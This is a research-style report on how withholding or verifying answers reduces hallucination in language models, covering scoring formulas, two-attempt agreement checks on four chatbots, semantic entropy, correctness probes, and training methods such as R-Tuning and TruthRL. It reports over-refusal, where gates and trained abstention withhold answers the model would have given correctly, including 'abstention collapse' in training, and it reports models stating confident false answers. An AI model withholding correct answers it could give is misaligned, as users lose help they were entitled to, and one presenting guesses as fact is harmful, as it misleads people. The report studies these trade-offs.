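# Withholding and verifying answers to prevent hallucination in language models: gains in reliability and limits on use

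## What it means to withhold or verify an answer, and how the cost is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions on almost any subject, and their prose is as fluent when the answer is false as when it is true. A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

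Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report asking three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know. Such errors come partly from training models to predict the next word. A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples because they follow patterns. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model whose training text never contained the date cannot infer it. The model can still complete the sentence "she was born on" with a plausible date, but it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors arise at this stage of training even when the text contains no falsehoods. Later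 training removes many of them, but not all.

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors: 23 said that hallucination should be distinguished from openly expressed uncertainty, and 4 said that their own work had done so. When Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 published methods, the detection methods flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident false ones. A filter can therefore score well largely by catching answers that already expressed uncertainty. This report uses the stricter definition, under which "I don't know" is never a hallucination.

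### Acting before the answer appears

Declining to answer is called abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, treats it as a spectrum from a flat refusal to an answer that expresses uncertainty. A system might abstain because nobody could answer the question as asked, because confidence in the draft answer is too low, or because answering would be unsafe or invade someone's privacy. Hallucination is mostly a problem of unanswerable questions and misplaced confidence, but a refusal on safety grounds also leaves the user without an answer.

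The simplest gate gives each draft answer a confidence score and withholds any draft that scores below a fixed threshold. A more demanding gate passes the draft to a verifier, which can be a program, a second model or a person. The verifier compares the draft with a reference and decides whether to release it. The reference may be a set of documents that the system fetches for the question (retrieval), a list of written rules, or a formal logic. If it is a formal logic, a person or program must first translate the answer from ordinary language into that logic, which is called formalisation.

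Other defences correct an answer after the model generates it. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes repair methods that locate the faulty passage and regenerate only that part. With repair, the user always gets an answer. But the replacement text comes from the same sort of generator as the original and may also be false, and if the repair runs after the answer is displayed, the reader may already have acted on it. A gate avoids that problem by withholding some answers, which means the user sometimes gets nothing.

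The word "proactive" has different meanings in the literature. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, reserve it for prevention, which they define as changing the training data or the training process. They call anything that improves an output after generation mitigation, so a check just before release would not be proactive. However, their chapter on prevention also covers methods that run while the model is answering, such as sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (2025) applies the word to a step at answer time, in which a critic model scores a plan for checking a claim and, if the score is too low, sends the plan back for revision before any tool runs. The meaning used below is close to the second. A proactive defence withholds an answer or checks it before it reaches the user. This includes both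 models trained to abstain and separate programs that withhold answers.

### Where the answers go missing

Domain applicability is the range of subjects, question types, languages and settings in which a system still gives useful answers. A defence can shrink that range by removing answers at about the same rate everywhere, or by removing most answers in some subjects and few in others. The uneven loss is harder to notice from an overall figure. A defence may not work at all without the reference it needs, whether that is documents on the subject, written rules, a formal language that can express the question, or labelled examples (questions with known answers) from which to set a threshold.

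Whoever sets a threshold needs to know how often answers at a given score are right, and that rate may differ between kinds of question. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of open models, found that an external threshold controlled how many questions the models answered, but the benefit depended on the threshold chosen and on whether the labelled examples matched the questions.

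### Counting the cost

In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. Its developers add a gate that withholds 240 of the wrong answers and 100 of the right ones. Users now see 600 right answers, 60 wrong ones and 340 abstentions. In the table, R stands for right answers released, W for wrong answers released, A for abstentions, and N for all questions.

| Measure | Formula | No gate | Gate |
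|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (R + W) / N | 100% | 66% |
| Selective error rate | W / (R + W) | 30% | 9.1% |
| Accuracy | R / N | 70% | 60% |
| Hallucination rate | W / (W + A) | 100% | 15% |
| Net score | 100 × (R − W) / N | 40 | 54 |
| Over-refusal | right answers withheld / right answers before the gate | 0% | 14.3% |

Coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and the selective error rate (the share of those answers that are wrong) should be read together, since neither is very informative alone. The other measures each combine the two into a single number, which requires assigning a value to an abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give these values in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. Accuracy counts an abstention the same as a wrong answer, so the gate seems to make the system worse, while the net score counts it as halfway between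 right and wrong, and the gate seems a clear improvement.

The formula for the hallucination rate comes from Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. (The benchmark also has a category for partly correct answers, which add to the denominator here and to the total number of questions in the other formulas.) The rate starts at 100% because the ungated model never abstained, so every question it failed on produced a false answer. Kalai and colleagues use the same name for wrong answers divided by all questions, which would put the example at 30% before the gate and 6% after. The same 60 wrong answers can therefore be reported as 6%, 9.1% or 15%, depending on the formula.

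"Accuracy" can be just as misleading. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts a correct abstention as a correct response. If the 240 withheld errors count as correct abstentions, the gate raises accuracy from 70% to 84% by that definition, but lowers it to 60% by the ordinary one.

A falling hallucination rate does not show that the gate can tell good answers from bad. If it withheld 340 answers at random, on average 462 right and 198 wrong ones would remain, and the hallucination rate in the table would still drop from 100% to about 37%. The selective error rate would stay at 30%, revealing that the gate was not separating right answers from wrong ones, and the net score would fall to 26. In the example, 71% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with the 30% expected by chance, and this difference measures how well the gate picks out wrong answers.

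In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Kalai and colleagues make the penalty adjustable, so that a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L. With a probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above zero only when p exceeds L / (1 + L). This break-even point is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The gate in the example gives up 100 right answers to avoid 240 wrong ones, so it is worth using whenever a wrong answer does more than about 0.42 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may not be true for a trivia game, but it surely is for drug doses. At a penalty of 3, the gate raises the score from −20 to 42.

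Even with a sensible penalty for wrong answers, a system that abstains from every question gets a net score of zero, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed fourth among the 36 models they tested.

Papers also use different denominators for over-refusal, the withholding of an answer that would have been correct and acceptable. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains. If all 1,000 questions in the example have answers, that share is 34%, but most of those abstentions replaced an answer that would have been wrong. The 14.3% in the table uses the denominator from *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026), which includes only questions that the same model answered correctly before the defence was added.

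Their measurements also show that the tradeoff can vary widely between models. They tested a check that samples several answers and abstains when they disagree, using small open models and a set of trivia questions. For Gemma-2-9B, the check cut wrong answers from 22.0% of questions to 11.3%, while right answers fell from 77.0% to 74.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it cut wrong answers from 14.8% to 2.1%, but right answers fell from 79.9% to 58.4%. The net score, right answers minus wrong ones, rose about 8 points for Gemma and fell about 9 for Llama, even though the check prevented more errors on Llama.

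### One threshold, two subjects

Now suppose that 500 of the 1,000 questions are about a subject that the model's training text covers well, and the other 500 are about one it covers thinly. The gate and its threshold stay the same.

| | Well documented | Thinly documented |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong before the gate | 460 / 40 | 240 / 260 |
| Right / wrong after the gate | 435 / 25 | 165 / 35 |
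| Coverage | 92% | 40% |
| Selective error rate | 8% → 5.4% | 52% → 17.5% |
| Right answers lost | 5.4% | 31% |
| Net score | 84 → 82 | −4 → 26 |

The overall coverage of 66% combines two subjects with very different coverage. People who ask about the thinly documented subject get an answer two times in five, and those answers are more than three times as likely to be wrong as answers about the well-documented one. Most of the lost answers are on the thinly documented subject, but so is nearly all of the benefit, because without the gate more than half of the answers there would have been false. On the well-documented subject, the gate slightly lowered the net score because 25 of the 40 answers it withheld were right.

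The gap in coverage would appear even with a perfectly calibrated confidence score. A score is calibrated if stated confidence matches how often the answers are right, so that answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time. Such a score would still put more of the answers on thinly documented subjects below the threshold, because more of them have a low chance of being right. Bad calibration in one subject widens the gap.

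*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) applied the same threshold to every language in MASSIVE, a collection of commands to voice assistants. Coverage, the share of commands answered rather than withheld, ranged across languages from 43% to 73% at a threshold of 0.7, and from 15% to 53% at 0.95. The natural remedy is a separate threshold for each language, but this requires labelled examples in each language, and few were available. Thresholds fitted to so few examples exceeded their error limit on new questions in 47% of trials.

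An older result suggests that a stricter threshold will not close the gap in errors either. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and let them abstain when confidence was low. In a task that required judging whether one sentence follows from another, cutting average coverage to half raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the group of examples where the program did worst, and from 77% to 95% on the next-worst group. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a set of photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as abstentions rose, because confident predictions in that group were more likely to be wrong than doubtful ones.

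### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold gives a different pair of values for coverage and selective error. Plotting these pairs gives the risk-coverage curve, where "risk" means the selective error rate. In the example, two points on the curve are 30% error at full coverage and 9.1% at 66%. A gate that withheld answers at random would give a flat line at 30%, while a good gate's curve falls well below that line. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so it summarizes a gate's performance in one number without requiring a choice of threshold.

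The idea comes from selective prediction, the study of programs that may decline to predict. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named the risk-coverage trade-off and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learning method could achieve. They credit the option to reject an input to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. A program can achieve zero risk by rejecting every input, so they asked how much coverage is possible with a guarantee of no errors. Their method keeps every hypothesis that fits the training examples and predicts only where all of them agree. If the set of hypotheses is finite and the data are noise-free, the share of rejected inputs shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. This is not guaranteed for an infinite set. Even for classifiers that draw a straight boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener give a case in which any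 method that guarantees zero error must reject every input.

The curve also allows fair comparisons between models where single scores mislead. Zhang and colleagues imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and is right on 99% of those, and another that answers 80% and is right on 90%. The first gives far fewer wrong answers and the second far more right ones, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to abstain. The second might also reach 99% if it released only its most confident 5%, so a fair test compares error at the same coverage. That is easy with an adjustable threshold outside the model, but a model trained to abstain usually gives only one point on the curve. Writing the desired threshold into the prompt is a poor substitute, at least for the open models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, where the format for abstaining changed behaviour far more than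 the threshold's value did.

A verifier that only passes or fails an answer also gives a single point on the curve. It is sound if it passes only answers that are correct by its own reference, which puts it at the zero-risk end, where the only loss is in coverage. But a sound verifier will still pass a wrong answer if the policy document is out of date or the translation into logic misstates the question.

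## Four models that answer only when two attempts agree

The simplest way to verify a chatbot's answer is to ask the same model the same question again and see whether the two answers agree. Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. All four came out in the second half of 2025 and now have successors, so the results are more useful for understanding the check than for choosing a model.

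The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One is about the years in which Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Wei and colleagues (2024) introduced the set in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* and graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those it is not confident about.

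Each model writes two answers independently, then receives the question with both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the system releases the first answer, and otherwise it replies "I don't know". This check needs no reference documents and no threshold. For the comparison without the check, Kalai and colleagues averaged the scores of the same two answers, so the difference between the conditions does not come from one condition drawing better answers by chance.

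They report the share of right answers and the net score. The other columns below are calculated from those two figures. The share of wrong answers is the share of right answers minus the net score. Because the inputs are rounded, it can be off by a point, and the last column is even less precise, especially for Claude.

| Model | Right | Net score | Wrong (derived) | Coverage (derived) | Selective error rate (derived) | Right answers lost per error avoided (derived) |
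|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 | 28% → 9% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 | 44% → 14% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 | 47% → 15% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 | 30% → 20% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% | 0.30 |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. GPT-5 had the best ratio, losing about one right answer for every four errors avoided. Gemini had the worst, losing about one for every two, because most of its answers were right to begin with. Even after the check, more than a third of Claude's released answers were wrong, as were a quarter of GPT-5's.

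Requiring two attempts to agree filters out wrong answers best when those answers vary. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of attempts, so that two attempts are both right 36% of the time. If the wrong answers vary widely, two attempts will almost never agree on one. If the wrong answer is always the same, two attempts will agree on it 16% of the time, and about three in ten released answers will be false. A wrong answer that the model gives every time always passes. The check also withholds some right answers. When the model is right in 95% of attempts, two attempts still agree on the right answer 90% of the time, so most of the lost right answers come from questions where the model was partly guessing.

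In the experiment, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok passed the check, compared with two thirds of Claude's. Claude had already declined a third of the questions without any check. Its answers to those questions would probably have varied most, so the errors that remained were more often ones it repeated on both attempts.

Some of the surviving errors may be correct answers marked wrong. *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, in the documentation for Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, lists noisy and incorrect labels among SimpleQA's faults. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer twice will pass the agreement check and still be marked wrong.

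### Why a useful check looks like a loss

The check lowered all four models' accuracy, the usual measure, since withholding an answer can never raise that score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares accuracy scoring to a multiple-choice exam. A model that guesses "September 10" for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some answer always has a chance of being right.

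This matters because developers choose between models and training methods partly by their scores. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. A fair reply with some hallucinations scores 5 or 6, while one that does not help the user scores 3 or 4. An honest abstention would probably get the lower score. Even on SimpleQA, which grades abstentions separately, developers often report accuracy as the main result.

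On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. Ranking the two by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave almost four times as many false answers. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a gate that required 99% certainty from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The gate lowered the model's score from 14.31 to 13.98 when errors carried no penalty, and raised it from −1.38 to −0.78 when each error lost a point.

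Kalai and colleagues think that adding more hallucination benchmarks will not work as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They propose writing the scoring rule into each question on the main benchmarks, which they call an open rubric. The rule can state a penalty L for a wrong answer, or it can drop the penalty and give partial credit for abstaining, set at the break-even confidence t = L / (1 + L), which is 0.75 for L = 3. If a model is 80% sure of its answer, its expected score with partial credit is 0.80 for answering and 0.75 for abstaining, so it should answer. With the penalty, its expected score is 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 for answering and 0 for abstaining, so it should still answer. The partial-credit version is easier to follow because the credit equals the confidence a model needs to answer.

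When Kalai and colleagues told the models the rule, the two-attempt check improved every score:

| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The small gains in the first column come from a second try at the question. Errors carried no penalty in that condition, so the model had no reason to abstain and always released the better of its two answers. That is how a system should behave when errors aren't penalized, but it means that the open rubric did not make abstention itself improve the score on an accuracy test.

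Telling Grok 4 about the penalty raised its net score from 2 to 22 (second column), about the same as the 21 it reached with the check alone. Claude scored 14 with either method. For these two models, the instruction worked about as well as the check without requiring a second answer and a judging step. The check worked better for Gemini and GPT-5, and all four models scored highest with both methods combined.

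### When nobody states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their prompts, so a test with an open rubric measures how a model behaves under an instruction it will seldom receive. A company could put the penalty for errors in the standing instructions of its medical or legal product, but it would first have to decide how bad an error is, and the model would then have to act on that penalty.

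The evidence that models do so is mixed. The four models in the experiment generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Even with the check, their scores would not always be above zero. Applying a penalty of 3 to the results in the first table, where the models did not know the rule, gives scores with the check of about 34 for Gemini, 0 for GPT-5, −9 for Grok and −26 for Claude.

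Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got less encouraging results from 11 leading models on school arithmetic, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, even though at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. Part of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues may come from the questions, because a model can reason its way to a confident wrong answer more easily in science than when asked for an obscure date.

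In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention of small open models from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less. The models barely followed the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability that their answer was right, so uncertainty about their own knowledge does not fully explain the problem.

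An agreement test avoids this difficulty because the user does not have to supply a number and the model assesses itself only by comparing two texts. However, two attempts allow only one level of strictness, so the test cannot be stricter about drug doses than about film trivia. More attempts allow finer control over strictness.

### Measuring the spread of meanings

The best-known method with many attempts is semantic entropy, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It has four steps:

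1. Sample several answers to the same question, with the randomness setting high enough for them to differ. Ten is a common number.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second, smaller model tests whether each of two answers implies the other, and if so they belong together. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" form one group.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.
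4. Withhold the answer if H exceeds a threshold.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, H is about 1.03 (with natural logarithms), and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. The two-attempt check is the smallest case, where H is 0 if the answers agree and 0.69 if they differ. Answers are grouped by meaning because a model can express one fact in many ways, and comparing exact words would raise H even when only the phrasing differed.

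Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for what they call confabulations, a subset of hallucinations in which the wrong answer is arbitrary, so another attempt would probably produce a different one. Later writers have sometimes been less careful about this distinction. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025) calls the method "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows", on the grounds that it needs no retraining and works across models.

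Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested something close to that proposal on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions: general trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical research (BioASQ) and medical exam questions rewritten without the answer options (MedicalQA). With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, a large share of questions had an entropy of almost zero. Some of the answers to these questions were correct and others were hallucinations, so an entropy threshold could not reliably separate them.

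Their remedy adds a correctness probe, a simple classifier trained on questions with known answers. It uses the model's internal activations just before the model starts to answer to predict whether the answer will be right. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy was the better detector for Llama and Ministral, the probe was better for Qwen, and the two tied for Gemma. The table shows averages over the four models; those for the combination are derived from the results for each model. "Detection" is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so random scoring would give 0.5. "Missed target" is the average gap between the target error rates, which ranged from 5% to 30%, and the actual rates.

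| Questions | Right with no gate | Detection, entropy alone | Detection, with probe | Missed target, entropy alone | Missed target, with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 8 points | 5 points |
| BioASQ | 44% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 11 points | 16 points |
| MedicalQA | 21% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 41 points | 49 points |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the probe with entropy generally improves on entropy alone. This holds for entropy measures that need less computation than semantic entropy. For example, adding the probe to a score based on the probabilities of the words in a single answer raised average detection on TriviaQA from 0.65 to 0.81. With semantic entropy, average detection improves only on trivia. Each test set had about 150 questions, so the small differences in detection are weak evidence.

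The drop from trivia to medicine is much larger than any difference between the methods. These small models got about four in five medical questions wrong, so a gate had few correct answers to let through. The last two figures for MedicalQA are so high partly because Phillips and colleagues entered the ungated model's error rate wherever no answer could pass at a given target. In practice, such a gate would have refused every question. Larger models know more medicine and would surely lose fewer answers, but these results don't support using semantic entropy in a clinic without testing it on that clinic's model and questions.

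### Errors that the model repeats

An agreement test lets through any mistake that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted such mistakes by drawing 15 extra answers to each question and finding the cases where all 15 repeated the same false claim. They compared models from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that trend continues, agreement tests will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

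Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors well, with scores between 0.82 and 0.92, but scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on consistent errors, which is roughly chance or worse. The low scores are almost inevitable because semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, and consistent errors don't vary. Probes of the model's internal activations also did worse on consistent errors. This result is more informative because it suggests that such errors look much like knowledge inside the model as well.

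Different models seldom share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a second probe on another model's activations as it read the answer, and combining the two probes improved detection for every model they tried. Kalai and colleagues used the same model for both attempts and the judging. Taking the second attempt from a different company's model might catch more of the remaining errors, but it would also withhold right answers that only one of the two models gave.

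How often errors repeat depends on the subject. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 mostly older open models the same multiple-choice questions in several equivalent formats, such as with the options reordered. On Med-HALT, a medical question set, accuracy differed by less than half a point between formats, yet the models changed their answers to more than half of the questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the errors were mostly stable. An agreement test would therefore miss common misconceptions but catch much of the medical guesswork. It would also withhold many correct medical answers, because those were unstable too, which fits the poor results on MedicalQA. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that hallucination detectors mainly detect consistency, not correctness.

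Supplying documents does not necessarily help. The gate in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* combined agreement among three answers with stability under rephrasing and word overlap with the supplied text. In ten cases where two supplied sources contradicted each other and the model should have abstained, the gate let GPT-4o answer seven times. The model had consistently followed one source, so its answers agreed with each other and could be found in the text. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, the model abstained in all ten cases, though the sample is small and the model is old.

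Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, look for disagreement before the model answers. Their method has the model consider a question from several standpoints, such as different disciplines, legal contexts or periods, and abstain if its knowledge from one conflicts with its knowledge from another. This could expose some errors that plain repetition would miss, but not a myth that appears from every standpoint.

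### Long answers, open questions and cost

SimpleQA suits an agreement test because its answers are short and each question has one accepted answer. A biography may contain twenty claims. If each has a 95% chance of matching in a second attempt, the two versions will match completely only 36% of the time. A judge that requires a complete match would withhold most biographies, even if only a date differed, while a more lenient judge would let a false date through. The natural solution is to compare claims one at a time and withhold only those that don't match.

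Questions with many good answers cause the opposite problem. A model asked to recommend a novel about the sea might name *Moby-Dick* once and *Lord Jim* the next time. The meanings differ, so semantic entropy is high, but neither answer is a hallucination. The same applies to advice, essay plans and much computer code. Phillips and colleagues, who tested only short answers, say it is unclear whether their findings extend to long or open-ended ones. Kalai and colleagues call their division of replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining deliberately simple. It has no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1837".

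The check also takes three model calls instead of one, two for the answers and one for the judgement, and the user sees nothing until the last has finished. The SimpleQA experiment cost $2,779, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to the long reasoning these models do before answering. Semantic entropy with ten samples needs ten extra answers plus the comparisons between them. A probe trained to predict the entropy from a single pass avoids most of that computation, but in tests by Phillips and colleagues it lowered average detection from 0.83 to 0.75 on trivia and from 0.70 to 0.61 on medical questions.

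A system can save money by asking again only when needed. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a series of models to abstain, ranging from very cautious to not cautious at all, and passed each question down the series until one answered. On competition mathematics, this method averaged 1.58 queries per question and reached 90.0% accuracy, close to that of a majority vote over 16 answers.

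## General models trained to say they do not know

An agreement test adds two more model calls to every question without changing the model. Developers can instead train a model to abstain in its first answer, which adds no delay and requires no threshold. But training fixes the model's caution before anyone knows which questions it will face, so a model that learned when to abstain on trivia may abstain at the wrong times in medicine or arithmetic.

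### Learning from examples

The older method is fine-tuning, in which developers continue a model's training on example answers. R-Tuning, which Hanning Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, builds these examples by testing the model on questions with known answers. If the model can answer a question, the example gives the right answer, and if it can't, the example gives "I don't know". In *TruthRL* (2025), Wei, Yang and colleagues built a strict version that draws 256 answers to each question from the model and uses "I don't know" only if all 256 are wrong.

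Ordinary fine-tuning shows the model the right answer to every question, including ones it could not have answered. This teaches it to state things it does not know. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 75% of questions wrongly after ordinary fine-tuning, up from 53% before.

Models trained to say "I don't know" tend to say it too often, including on questions they would have answered correctly. Altinisik and colleagues measured this for a similar method called knowledge probing. On trivia, it cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers by more than two thirds, to 6.9% of questions, but right answers also fell, from 77.0% to 64.3%, a loss of about one in six. The sampling check they ran on the same model left more wrong answers but reduced right answers by only three percentage points.

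Their own method, VeriFY, trains a check of this kind into the model. The model learns to write a first answer, write and answer a related question, answer the original question again, and abstain if its two answers conflict. Many of the training examples contain wrong first answers so that the model learns to recognize conflicts. VeriFY leaves those passages out of the training objective so that the model does not learn the false facts. After this training, Gemma-2-9B gave 74.3% right answers and 9.7% wrong ones, slightly better than the sampling check on both counts. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic models, reports using the same five-step training.

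### Scoring abstentions separately

Reinforcement learning does not need example answers, because the model writes its own. A program or second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most such training scores answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing, just as accuracy tests do. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

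The training algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of answers to each question and scores each answer relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. With right-or-wrong scoring, both get −1, so both advantages are zero and the model doesn't learn which was better. With three-way scoring, the abstention gets 0 and the wrong answer gets −1, so their advantages are 1 and −1. If the group instead contains an abstention and a right answer, the abstention has the negative advantage. Three-way scoring therefore encourages abstention on questions the model gets wrong and discourages it on questions the model can answer.

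Wei and colleagues trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on that set and three others. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B without supplied documents. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
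| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained on nearly the same share of questions, so the comparison is fair. R-Tuning removed more than a third of the wrong answers, but the error rate among the answers it still gave (the selective error rate) did not improve, much as if it had withheld answers at random. TruthRL removed more wrong answers and lost almost no right ones. R-Tuning worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it cut the selective error rate from 73% to 54%, but TruthRL cut it to 41%.

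TruthRL did not make these models reliable. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts in sequence, Llama still answered 16.0% of the questions incorrectly and only 8.2% correctly.

The reward for abstaining determines how sure a model should be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention a, and the answer has probability p of being right, then answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a) / 2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a, this time supplying documents with the questions. The share of right answers can be calculated from their other figures.

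| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance, but their measure adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which matches a reward of zero. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, the scores are about −23, −2 and 3, and the most cautious model does best. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of this reward controls the trade-off, and that moderate rewards reduced accuracy less in larger models. In the method *TIAR* (2026) describes, the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and training sets the abstention reward to 2t −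 1. With that reward, the formula gives a break-even confidence of exactly t, so one model could in principle answer questions about both trivia and drug doses, at different risk levels.

Three-way scoring can also fail during training. When a question is too hard, a group may contain seven wrong answers and one abstention. The abstention then has an advantage of about 2.6, which pushes the model very strongly towards abstaining. *KARL* (2026) found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what the model learns about abstaining, and calls the resulting failure "abstention collapse". A model that moves too quickly towards abstention makes fewer attempts at hard questions, so it has fewer chances to find the right answers.

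### The internal switch

All these methods assume that the model has some internal signal of whether it can answer. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside models, have found such signals and some reasons why the signals fail to prevent hallucinations.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* reviews evidence that at least some models refuse by default. A circuit that produces refusals stays active until features representing a known person, place or thing suppress it, which lets the model answer. This suggests that a hallucination can arise when a familiar name suppresses the refusal but the model lacks the particular fact requested. Other work in the review found that a very small number of neurons encode whether a question is ambiguous.

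*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested a different explanation, that models abstain because certain topics or phrasings look difficult. It gave models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and compared how well the model's confidence and the question's difficulty and wording predicted whether the model abstained. It reports causal evidence that confidence drives the decision.

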